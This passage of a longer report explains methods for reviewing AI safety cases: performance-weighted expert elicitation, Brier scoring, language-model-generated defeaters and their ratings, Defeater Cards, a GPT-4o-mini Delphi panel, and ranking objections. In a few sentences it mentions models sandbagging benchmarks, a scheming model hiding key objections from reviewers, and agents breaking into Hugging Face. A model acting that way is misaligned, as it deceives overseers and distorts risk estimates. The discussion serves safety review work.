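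Calibration alone would reward very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the true answer and all the experts' quantiles, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this range that an interval takes up, the information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, averaged over all seed questions. The score is higher when the expert puts a lot of probability into a small part of the range.

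For example, let the range be 0 to 100. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 gets an information score of 0, because these answers spread the probability evenly over the whole range. Answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Suppose expert A averages 0.23 over the seed questions, and B and C average 1.15. The weight is calibration times information, and an expert whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight at all:

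| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 65% |
| B | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 35% |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.0002 | 0% |

Analysts can fix the cut-off in advance, or they can score the combined forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert and choose the cut-off that gives the highest score.

The weights can then be used to combine the experts' answers to the target question. If A, B and C see chances of 20%, 5% and 1% that the shutdown takes more than 24 hours, the weighted answer is 0.65 × 20% + 0.35 × 5%, or about 15%. An equal average would give about 9%, mainly because C's confident answer would count as much as A's.

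Experts with scores like C's are common. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports similar results from 33 later studies, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. This is a good reason to test experts, since a long list of publications evidently does not guarantee good calibration.

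Some of these experts may have been unlucky in a way the score does not allow for, because the formula treats the seed questions as independent. If all 20 questions are about cyberattacks in one unusually quiet year, a well-calibrated expert may get most of them wrong for the same reason. Calleo (2026) simulated this in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. With 30 seed questions and a strong common influence, about 26% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. With 100 questions, the figure rose as high as 68%.

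The simplest correction is to calculate with a smaller, "effective" number of questions. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, though this estimate depends on how one models the dependence. If the 20 questions in the example were equivalent to 13, B's calibration would rise from 0.10 to 0.26, and B's weight from 35% to 57%. With the experts' answers unchanged, the combined chance of a late shutdown would fall from 15% to about 11%.

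### Do the weights improve the answers?

The scores partly reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions. It is harder to show that weighting experts by their scores gives better answers to other questions.

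Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but this comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights. Such a test can overstate how well the weights would do on new questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* makes this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies. It adds that the researchers in that comparison measured success by calibration times information, which is what Cooke's weights reward.

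Colson and Cooke addressed the first objection by using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test the result. They repeated this for every possible split of that size. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about once in 1,000 times.

The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, they were about twice as informative as equal weights, but their average calibration score was about 25% lower. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands. Still, someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model may reasonably prefer a wide range to a narrower one that misses the truth more often.

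The second objection still applies to the 26 wins, because Colson and Cooke also measured success by calibration multiplied by information. Eggstaff and colleagues instead checked which method's median was closer to the true answer. The median from performance weights was closer in 74% of 75 million comparisons, but these comparisons reuse the questions from 62 studies in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million separate tests would be.

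Other researchers found less of an advantage for performance weights. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, used the rest to predict it, and found that the weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight, and the combined forecast for tails is 50%. If we leave out one tail and predict it from the other tosses, those tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the forecast for tails drops to 32%. This seems to be a flaw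 in the test, but Cooke is defending his own method, and it would be good for people with no stake in it to repeat the 80% test on new studies.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) discusses Bolger and Rowe's point that equal weights are simpler and avoid the uncertainty in assigning weights. Hanea and Nane, who favour Cooke's model, accept that equal weights often do well for best estimates, and recommend them when every expert is badly calibrated. A review with enough seed questions can report both the equal-weighted and the performance-weighted results. If the developer would release the model at 9% but not at 15%, the board should know that its decision depends on how the organisers weighted the experts.

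### Scoring yes-or-no answers

The model works with quantities, but many doubts about a safety case have yes-or-no answers. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no questions, but according to Hanea and Nane, hardly anyone has used it, and it needs many more seed questions. They also advise against mixing the two kinds of question in one exercise.

The Brier score is a simpler measure for yes-or-no questions. For one question, it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The organisers average this over all questions, and lower is better. An expert who gives a 20% chance that a drill will miss its deadline scores 0.04 if the drill meets the deadline and 0.64 if it misses. Experts do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

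Suppose two out of ten drills fail. An expert who said 20% each time gets an average score of 0.16, one who said 5% gets 0.18, and one who said 50% gets 0.25. The gap between the first two is small because the score squares errors, so being 15 percentage points too low adds only 0.15², or about 0.02.

Colson and Cooke object to adding up such scores. If an expert gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, the total is the same after 50 heads and 50 tails as after 100 heads, so it can't show whether 50% was right. Organisers can still use the total to compare experts who answered the same questions. After 100 heads, an expert who had said 90% every time would score 0.01 per toss, far better than the 0.25 of the expert who said 50%. To check whether events that an expert gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, organisers should collect all those events and count how many happened.

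### How recent AI risk studies ask experts

Murray and colleagues, whose team at the organisation SaferAI included Stephen Barrett, used the IDEA protocol to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their December 2025 method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage per success.
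3. Estimate these figures for attackers without AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how the figures would change with AI models of different abilities.
6. Combine everything by simulation.

In the fifth step, the experts imagine a model that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group could use it to develop a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The answers form a curve relating benchmark results to risk, which the researchers can reuse when a new model comes out.

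Each run of the simulation uses the figures of just one expert, picked at random with equal probability. This avoids the incoherent combinations that can result from taking answers to different questions from different experts. Experts who disagree widely also produce a wide range of results, instead of an average that hides the disagreement.

To test the review process, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was going to check, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, which shows that the expert was reading carefully. But the test involved only one expert, and catching three planted errors doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

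The process takes each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so the researchers also tried panels of language models. The researchers warn that the method probably underestimates rare, very large losses. It also assumes that the benchmark results are accurate. If models deliberately did badly on the tests, the estimated risk would be too low in every scenario at once, and Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if it were included.

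In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked a much broader question, surveying 272 experts in three Delphi rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts divided their probability for the next five years among five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss. Assuming that organisations continue their current practices, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming practical countermeasures, it still gave five risks a chance above 10%, and all 24 a chance above 5%.

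Among the five most severe risks, Saeri and colleagues report the highest probability, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. This estimate covers the whole world over five years, so it does not directly give a starting probability for a safety case about one company's model. The risks also overlap, since an AI that helps make a biological weapon could belong in two categories. And one expert may have been thinking of a million deaths and another of a $100 billion loss, which is much less severe.

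The 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates may vary much more widely. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is more useful for checking a safety case's scope, because a reviewer can ask why the case leaves out a risk that the panel rated highly.

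### What could serve as seed questions

Neither study gave extra weight to experts who had done well on seed questions. This would be very hard to do for catastrophes, because nobody has a list of 20 AI disasters whose outcomes the experts don't already know. Organisers can instead ask about the smaller events that a safety case depends on.

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they concern the same subject as the target questions, and whether they ask about the future or the past. For the emergency shutdown, they could look like this:

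| | Future result | Past result |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | How many hours will the next unannounced shutdown drill take? | How many hours did the developer need to withdraw a faulty model last year? |
| Related subject | How long will a cloud company's next major outage last? | How long did a software company take to withdraw a faulty update in a given year? |

The best seed questions ask about future results on the same subject as the target questions, because nobody can know or look up the answers. Past results on a related subject are a last resort. Past results from the developer's own files are often the most practical choice, but staff who may remember them need different questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop that has up to 35 target questions and lasts at least a day. The seed questions shouldn't all come from the same drill, because a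 single fault in it, such as a broken alarm, could spoil every answer.

Murray and colleagues suggest two other sources of real outcomes for checking predictions. One is uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Experts could record their predictions before the results come out. The other is data on real cyberattacks. One of the team's scenarios predicts a large rise in attacks in which criminals both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it, once AI models can solve nearly all the tasks in the BountyBench benchmark. Security companies should be able to see such a rise, but they would have trouble proving that AI caused it because AI models and attack patterns are both changing quickly.

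Experts who answer seed questions accurately may not be as accurate on the target questions. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Similarly, a person who predicts benchmark results well may know little about how executives behave under pressure. The seed questions for the shutdown should therefore include some about people, such as how long managers took to approve a costly safety measure.

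Organisers can't realistically test very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives 20 independent events a 1% chance each, and the true chance is 5%. There is still a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them will happen, in which case the expert's estimates will look accurate. To check a probability of one in a million, the organisers would need millions of comparable events. They can test whether an expert's estimates of detection and shutdown times are reliable, but if the same expert puts the yearly chance of a thousand deaths at one in ten million, the review should record that figure as an untested opinion, whatever the expert's calibration score.

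## Using language models to find and rate objections

Expert reviews, such as the one of Google DeepMind's safety case, can take months. A language model can list objections or give probabilities within minutes, so researchers have tried using models for both. There is fair evidence that models can find useful objections, but much less evidence that their probabilities are accurate.

### From a claim to a list of objections

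A reviewer can go through the argument claim by claim and give the model five things each time:

1. The claim in its exact wording, with the claim above it.
2. The evidence and the warrant.
3. The context, such as who uses the system and which safeguards are running.
4. An explanation of what a defeater is, with a request for evidence against the claim, doubts about the evidence, and doubts about the step between them.
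5. A form for the answers.

Writing objections in a set form makes vague ones easy to spot. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes a form with three parts: what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it is a problem.

People then have to filter the answers. Suppose the claim is that the developer takes the model offline within one day, and the evidence is a successful emergency test. A language model might return these four objections (invented for illustration), which reviewers check against the developer's documents:

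| Objection | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|
| The test took place on a weekday with all staff at work, so it is weak evidence about weekends. | Keep it. The test record confirms the day. |
| Unforeseen factors could delay the shutdown. | Discard it, because it names no factor. |
| The safety officer's backup phone has no signal in the server room. | Discard it, because the protocol involves no backup phone. |
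| Customers could go on running their own copies of the model. | Dismiss it, because no customer has a copy. Reopen it if the developer releases one. |

The third objection is a hallucination, a confident statement with no basis in the documents. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, argues that hallucinations do less damage here than elsewhere because engineers treat each defeater as a question, so a false one leads to too much caution rather than false confidence. This is mostly right, but false doubts can also do harm. Under Assurance 2.0, a doubt that nobody can dismiss leaves the claim unsupported, and invented doubts take time away from real ones. A long list can even create false confidence if a board takes it as proof that the search was complete.

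### What the first studies measured

In 2024 Usman Gohar and colleagues proposed CoDefeater, a process for finding defeaters with language models. They tried it on two systems and reported that the models found known defeaters and plausible ones that nobody had foreseen. Known defeaters make a good test because researchers can count how many the model misses, whereas someone has to judge whether a new one is any good. Rohlinger and colleagues call the results of this first trial a preliminary success. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, from the same year, used prompts that made the model write out its reasoning step by step, and described the quality of the results as relatively moderate.

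Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed numbers in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, the paper behind Viger's slides. They generated 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, a 317-part case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-part case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Reviewers rated the defeaters, and the developers of each case said which ones were reasonable. In a separate user study, eight practitioners used the method while working on safety cases.

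| Measure | Share of defeaters | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete about what, where and why | about 52% | Reviewers |
| Irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair | about 5% | Reviewers |
| A reasonable doubt or a real error | 25% | Developers of the two cases |
| Added to a safety case | about 32% | Practitioners in the user study |

The developers confirmed only about half as many objections as the reviewers found concrete, possibly because a concrete objection can still be wrong. The 25% confirmation rate may be too low if developers were reluctant to admit flaws in their own work. It also doesn't measure how many serious flaws the model missed, which matters more for a safety case.

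Viger reports that in the user study, the model missed about 23% of all the defeaters found and the humans missed about 30%, so neither could have replaced the other, at least in this small group. The practitioners found the model's list especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

The reviewers' ratings are less reliable than they appear. Reviewers scored each of a defeater's three parts ("what", "where" and "why") 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater for the collider was that the argument relied entirely on a single system for detecting lost beam. It scored 2 for "what" and "where", but only 1 for "why" because it assumed a fault without describing one.

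Two reviewers often disagreed about such scores. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score 42 times out of 75, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so chance would have produced about 57% agreement, and kappa is (0.56 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. The highest kappa in either case was 0.44, for "where". The reviewers agreed somewhat on where an objection pointed, but hardly at all on whether its reasoning was good.

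Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training a program to rate defeaters, using only those on which the two reviewers had agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means it reproduced every label. The program makes ratings more consistent, but training only on agreed cases leaves out the difficult ones. It also learns to predict a reviewer's score, and a false objection in the right form can get full marks.

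Other studies are often weaker. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a NASA survey, found 14 works on using language models with assurance arguments. Six proposed using the models to generate defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described any study of how well their idea worked, and some of those studies tested the model's knowledge of the notation, which shows little about whether it can find a flaw.

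### What newer models have done

*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) compares two later models, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro. Robin Bloomfield used both to extract claims from the report of an engineering project called Hardens and to propose defeaters. Both lists included many of the same core risks, such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements. Gemini's list also covered flaws in the safety argument itself, while ChatGPT's covered problems such as missing version control.

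The overlap between two lists of defeaters gives an estimate of how many defeaters are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by tagging and releasing one catch and then counting the tagged fish in a second. If the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries and share *m*, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 from lists of about 40 entries each. This implies that the lists shared about 23 entries and together contained about 57 different ones, with about 13 still to find.

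Bloomfield calls the result "not meaningful". The formula requires the two searches to be independent, but the models learned from much of the same text. If both tend to find the same easy defeaters and overlook the same difficult ones, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. The models missed the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to. A reviewer who knew the project could have worked out the specific defeater from that class, but others might not have.

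Models have since become much better at finding flaws in software. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed thousands of serious vulnerabilities that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found autonomously. This suggests that current models would also find more flaws in safety cases than those of 2024 did, but doesn't show how many more. A programmer can often confirm a vulnerability by attacking the software, but there is no such test for the objection that executives would hesitate to shut down a profitable model. Research on defeaters has also advanced more slowly than the models. The classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues posted in July 2026 was still trained on the 171 defeaters from 2024.

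*LLMs as Judges* explores whether models can review a safety case, not just suggest objections. It notes that earlier work had not tried to automate this task. An organiser who tries it should have a person rule on the objections, because if a model both raised and dismissed them, nobody would be checking for its mistakes.

### Defeater Cards

Once a model can produce 100 objections in an afternoon, reviewers need a way to keep track of them. The standard forms from *Defeater Cards* are meant for this. A team that includes the people behind CoDefeater posted them in June 2026. The right-hand column below fills in a card for the recovery software that restarted the model in the earlier red-teaming example:

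| Part of the card | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | Open, version 1 |
| What | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | Recovery software undoes the shutdown. Hazard analysis revealed it. |
| Why | Reason, assumptions, severity | The model stays available to attackers. High severity. |
| Who | Automated tools, or people and their expertise | Two safety engineers |
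| When | Trigger, frequency, stage in the system's life | Every shutdown after release |
| Where | Component, operating conditions | Recovery software, on all servers |
| How | Response, its reliability and limits, remaining risk | Block automatic recovery and repeat the test. |

The last field is for comments. The "who" field is especially useful for objections from a model, because reviewers can record which model and prompt produced them. If reviewers later discover that the model invents facts about emergency protocols, they can find every card that depends on it.

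To design the form, the team collected 46 papers, and two members independently sorted the problems these papers describe. Their sorting led to 16 criteria for good records, such as stating the version of the system and the expertise of the people who raised the defeater. The team then filled in cards for two systems, a drone that must avoid other aircraft and a circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more cards from seven systems.

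This shows that the form fits different subjects, but not that reviewers who use it find more flaws or make better decisions. The team leaves user studies for later. A complete form can also contain a weak argument, as the team's own drone card does. According to the card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a 2-second limit, which doesn't follow unless some of them were longer than 2 seconds. But the card puts both numbers side by side, where a reviewer can catch the problem.

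The team also warns of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out or misclassify defeaters to make a case look robust. Language models make it easier to pad a case with trivial objections.

### A Delphi panel made of one model

Barrett and colleagues wanted to know how likely each defeater is to stand. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds, and replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI:

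1. Each instance gets one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, so ten roles occur twice.
2. Each instance gives a probability between 0% and 100%.
3. A script calculates the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the answers spread. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the panel has reached consensus and stops.
4. Otherwise, each instance receives a summary with the individual answers and gives a new estimate. There are at most five rounds.
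5. The script combines the answers into a weighted average, in which the instances that changed their answers least between rounds count most.

The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1.5. At 0 the answers were too similar, and at 2 they were useless.

The weighting in the last step is questionable because it would give the most weight to an expert who ignores everyone else. If one instance answers 70%, 72% and 71% in three rounds and another answers 30%, 50% and 60%, the first gets about 15 times the weight of the second. Barrett and colleagues see stable answers as a sign of credibility, but the purpose of later rounds is to let people change their minds for good reasons.

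Before applying the method to safety, they tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions were posted after 1 December 2023, the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, and the outcomes were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters. This is surprising because the Metaculus forecasts were the last ones before each question closed, and the forecasters could have had more than six months of additional news.

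The result is less impressive than it sounds because calibration is only one part of accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who says 90% for the events that happen and 10% for the rest is less well calibrated, since the "90%" events happen every time, but gets a far better score of 0.01. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus did, and Barrett and colleagues attribute its better calibration to this. Comparing Brier scores would help show whether the panel could also tell likely events from unlikely ones.

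The panel's answers were more likely to be wrong on questions where its instances disagreed more, so the spread may help identify unreliable answers, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Many of the panel's largest disagreements with Metaculus were about politics and organisations. Whether executives would shut down a profitable model is also a question about an organisation, so this is a bad sign for the use Barrett and colleagues had in mind.

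### The eight ratings

The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber misuse template. They ran the whole procedure ten times, and the last column gives the standard deviation between runs in percentage points:

| Defeater | Mean probability that it stands | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own training data undermines the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may develop faster than monitoring | 71% | 6 |
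| Serious attacks may remain undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 |
| Developers see little of how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Barrett and colleagues correctly take the low spread as a sign that the method is consistent, but a consistent method can still be inaccurate. Running the same model ten times can reveal random variation but not an error that occurs in every run.

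The 50 instances can't reveal such an error either, because they share the same training and differ only in their roles and in chance. Telling an instance to answer as an economist doesn't give it any knowledge the model hadn't already learned. If the errors of any two instances have a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), averaging all 50 reduces the error about as much as averaging two independent experts.

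The eight defeaters also have no checkable outcomes. "Serious attacks may remain undisclosed" is almost certainly true as a statement about what is possible, so the 69% must refer to something else, and it is unclear what. A reviewer could instead ask how many days will pass between the first use of a new type of attack and the first public report of it. Every Metaculus question in the test had a definite answer, so good results on Metaculus don't carry over to the defeaters until someone rewrites them in this way.

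Taken literally, the ratings would make the safety case hopeless, with only about a 0.03% chance that none of the eight defeaters stands if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues caution that they rated an unfinished template, and they expect a developer to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

A reviewer in late 2026 shouldn't use the 19% for scheming as evidence that scheming is unlikely. The figure may partly reflect the wording, since this defeater is worded as a claim that models do scheme, while several of the others describe what "may" happen. The model's knowledge also ended before Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for abilities related to scheming, and long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

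GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so its results are a poor guide to how well AI can forecast in late 2026. Current models are far more capable and can search for recent information, so they would probably do better on similar questions. It is still unclear how well they judge doubts about a safety case, and an organiser who wants to rely on one should test it first. The model and a group of people should answer the same questions on the same day, before anyone knows the outcomes, and the organiser should compare their Brier scores. Old questions are risky for this test because a model with newer training data or web access may find the answers.

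### When a model helps and when it gets in the way

A model's list of defeaters is worth reading if enough of them are reasonable. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to check one. At the 25% rate that Viger and colleagues found, reviewers would need about 43 hours to check 171 defeaters and would find about 43 reasonable ones, or one per hour. If someone instead generates 2,000 defeaters and only 5% are reasonable, reviewers would need 500 hours and find one every five hours, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

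Something similar has happened in computer security. According to CERT-EU, HackerOne stopped accepting new reports for its Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, after receiving AI-generated reports of mixed quality. An organiser who pays outsiders for each flaw they find in a safety case, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, should expect such reports too. Paying only for flaws that the adjudicator upholds and limiting how many each person may submit would help.

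Even a short list of objections can harm a review if reviewers see it too early. Bloomfield found searching for defeaters with a model "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can displace actual thinking. Reviewers who start from a list of 20 sensible objections may spend their time on those and never ask what is missing. They should write down their own doubts first, as the Google DeepMind reviewers did, and then use the model to find more. For the same reason, experts should give their own probabilities before they see a model's. A figure such as 67% pulls later estimates towards it (anchoring), and a model's fluent explanation may make the figure more persuasive than it deserves to be.

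Using models from two companies may bring in some different objections, as it did for Bloomfield. The model that the safety case is about should not be the only one that searches the case for flaws. If that model is scheming, it has a reason to leave out the most important objections, and reviewers could not tell from its list that any were missing.

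## Ranking the objections and deciding when to stop

A review that uses critics, a red team and language models may produce a hundred objections to one safety case. Under Assurance 2.0, the case is incomplete until somebody has refuted each objection or knowingly accepted the remaining risk. The team therefore ranks objections to decide which to investigate first, not which to ignore. The order matters because one upheld objection can force the developer to change the system or the argument, which may waste work already done on the others.

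### Merging the list

Two objections are duplicates if the same evidence would settle both and the same change would fix both. "Attackers hide new types of attack" and "nobody reads the attack reports at weekends" both predict late detection, but a weekend rota would fix only the second, so they should stay separate. When the organiser merges objections, the record should still show who raised each one, because those names are needed later to estimate how many flaws everyone missed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and keeps the objections, which it calls defeaters, and the responses to them in the safety case itself.

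The number of people who raise an objection is a poor guide to its importance. Ten people may mention slow detection because it is obvious, while only one engineer knows that the recovery software restarts the model after a shutdown. If the organiser ranks objections by votes, the engineer's objection will end up at the bottom. An objection from a single person should stay on the list until the adjudicator rules on it.

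### Which objection to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Start with objections that threaten the logic of the argument, such as an attack on a reasoning step.
2. Continue with objections that, if upheld, would force the developer to restructure the argument or change large parts of the system.
3. Give each remaining objection a score, and take the highest first.

The score is (*w*ₚ × *P* + *w*ᵢ × *I*) / (*w*ₑ × *E*). Experts can estimate *P*, the probability that the objection will stand. *I* is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the objection, and *E* is the effort needed to settle it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights *w* let a team with few staff weight effort more heavily.

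The table applies this to three doubts about the 7-day shutdown, with all weights set to 1 and the 7-day claim as the top claim. All the figures are invented. Barrett and colleagues invented those for the first two doubts.

| Doubt | *P* | *I* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: new attacks stay unnoticed for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Pressure: decision-makers don't follow the shutdown protocol | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
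| Delay: reports lie unread between the steps | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

The team should investigate the delay objection first, despite its low score, because it challenges the warrant that links the three steps to the 7-day claim. Detection comes next, then pressure.

The score is good for finding a fatal objection quickly. Suppose the doubt about detection takes 6 days to settle and the doubt about pressure takes 8, and either would refute the 7-day claim if it proved correct. A team that starts with detection has a 75% chance of stopping after 6 days, so its expected time is 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 8 days. If it starts with pressure, its expected time is 8 + 0.35 × 6, or about 10 days. When objections are independent and each would be fatal, ranking them by probability divided by effort, highest first, gives the quickest order. The score is close to that ratio here because *I* is much smaller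 than *P*.

The score can rank trivial objections too high. An objection to a wrong date in a test record is almost certain to be upheld and takes minutes to check, so with *P* at 0.95, *I* at 0 and *E* at 0.05 it would score 19 and go to the top of the list. Multiplying *P* by *I* instead of adding them would give it a score of 0. It is simpler to correct such errors separately and score only objections that could change the decision. Barrett and colleagues recognise that *P* outweighs *I* in their example, and advise teams to try different weights.

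They also warn that their method treats objections as independent, even though one test may settle two of them or upholding one may make another irrelevant. For example, an unannounced shutdown drill could show both how long reports lie unread and whether decision-makers follow the protocol, so it may be worth running early even if neither doubt alone would justify it.

### Carrying confidence up the argument

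To find *I*, the team has to calculate how confidence in the parts affects confidence in the claim above them. The 7-day claim has seven components. Six of them are in this table, with Barrett and colleagues' invented figures:

| Step | Claim, given the evidence | Warrant for the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown | 80% | 70% | 56% |

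The seventh is the warrant that the steps follow without delay, at 80%.

The product method multiplies four figures, 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80, to get about 17%. If the team refuted the doubt about detection and the 60% rose to 85%, the result would be about 25%. The 0.08 in the ranking table is the difference between these two rounded figures.

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 100% minus confidence, and subtracts the total from 100% to get a lower bound on confidence in the claim. The seven doubts are 40, 20, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 20%, which add up to 150%. Subtracting this from 100% gives a negative number, so the lower bound is zero. These figures therefore guarantee no confidence in the 7-day claim, though it could still be true.

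Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the 7-day claim. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs a confidence of about 99.3%. The sum of doubts gives 99.29% (each component is allowed a doubt of 5%/7, or 0.71%), and the product method gives 99.27% (the seventh root of 0.95). Confidence that high would be hard to justify for a question such as whether executives will follow a protocol. An argument with 100 components would need about 99.95% for each.

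Even 95% may be far too low for a catastrophic risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how to allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million if the argument is right and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. If we are 95% confident in the argument, the overall yearly chance is about one in 20,000, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

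### When the parts depend on each other

The simple product method assumes that the parts fail independently, but detection, revision and shutdown may all depend on the same team and budget. If three parts have 90% confidence each, the product is 73%, but the true figure is 90% if they only ever fail together. Adding up the three 10% doubts leaves 70% confidence, which is safe in both cases. Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of the methods makes clear that this lower bound holds however the parts are related, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the sum of doubts also assumes independence.

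Both methods come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend either for general use. The results are very low for any large argument, and they take almost no account of why a claim has several parts. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the calculation according to how the parts support the claim. They show the difference with three parts at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the parts support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
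|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and they may depend on each other | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a different, equally important situation | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, independently of the others | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

For the 7-day shutdown, they consider multiplication exactly right because each step depends on the success of the one before. The experts must then estimate each step assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

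The last row of the table shows how much separate lines of support can add. Suppose testing makes us 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code makes us 90% confident. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Criminal chat groups and corporate security teams could be two such lines for detecting cyberattacks. The improvement depends on how independent the lines are. Two lines at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but otherwise the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

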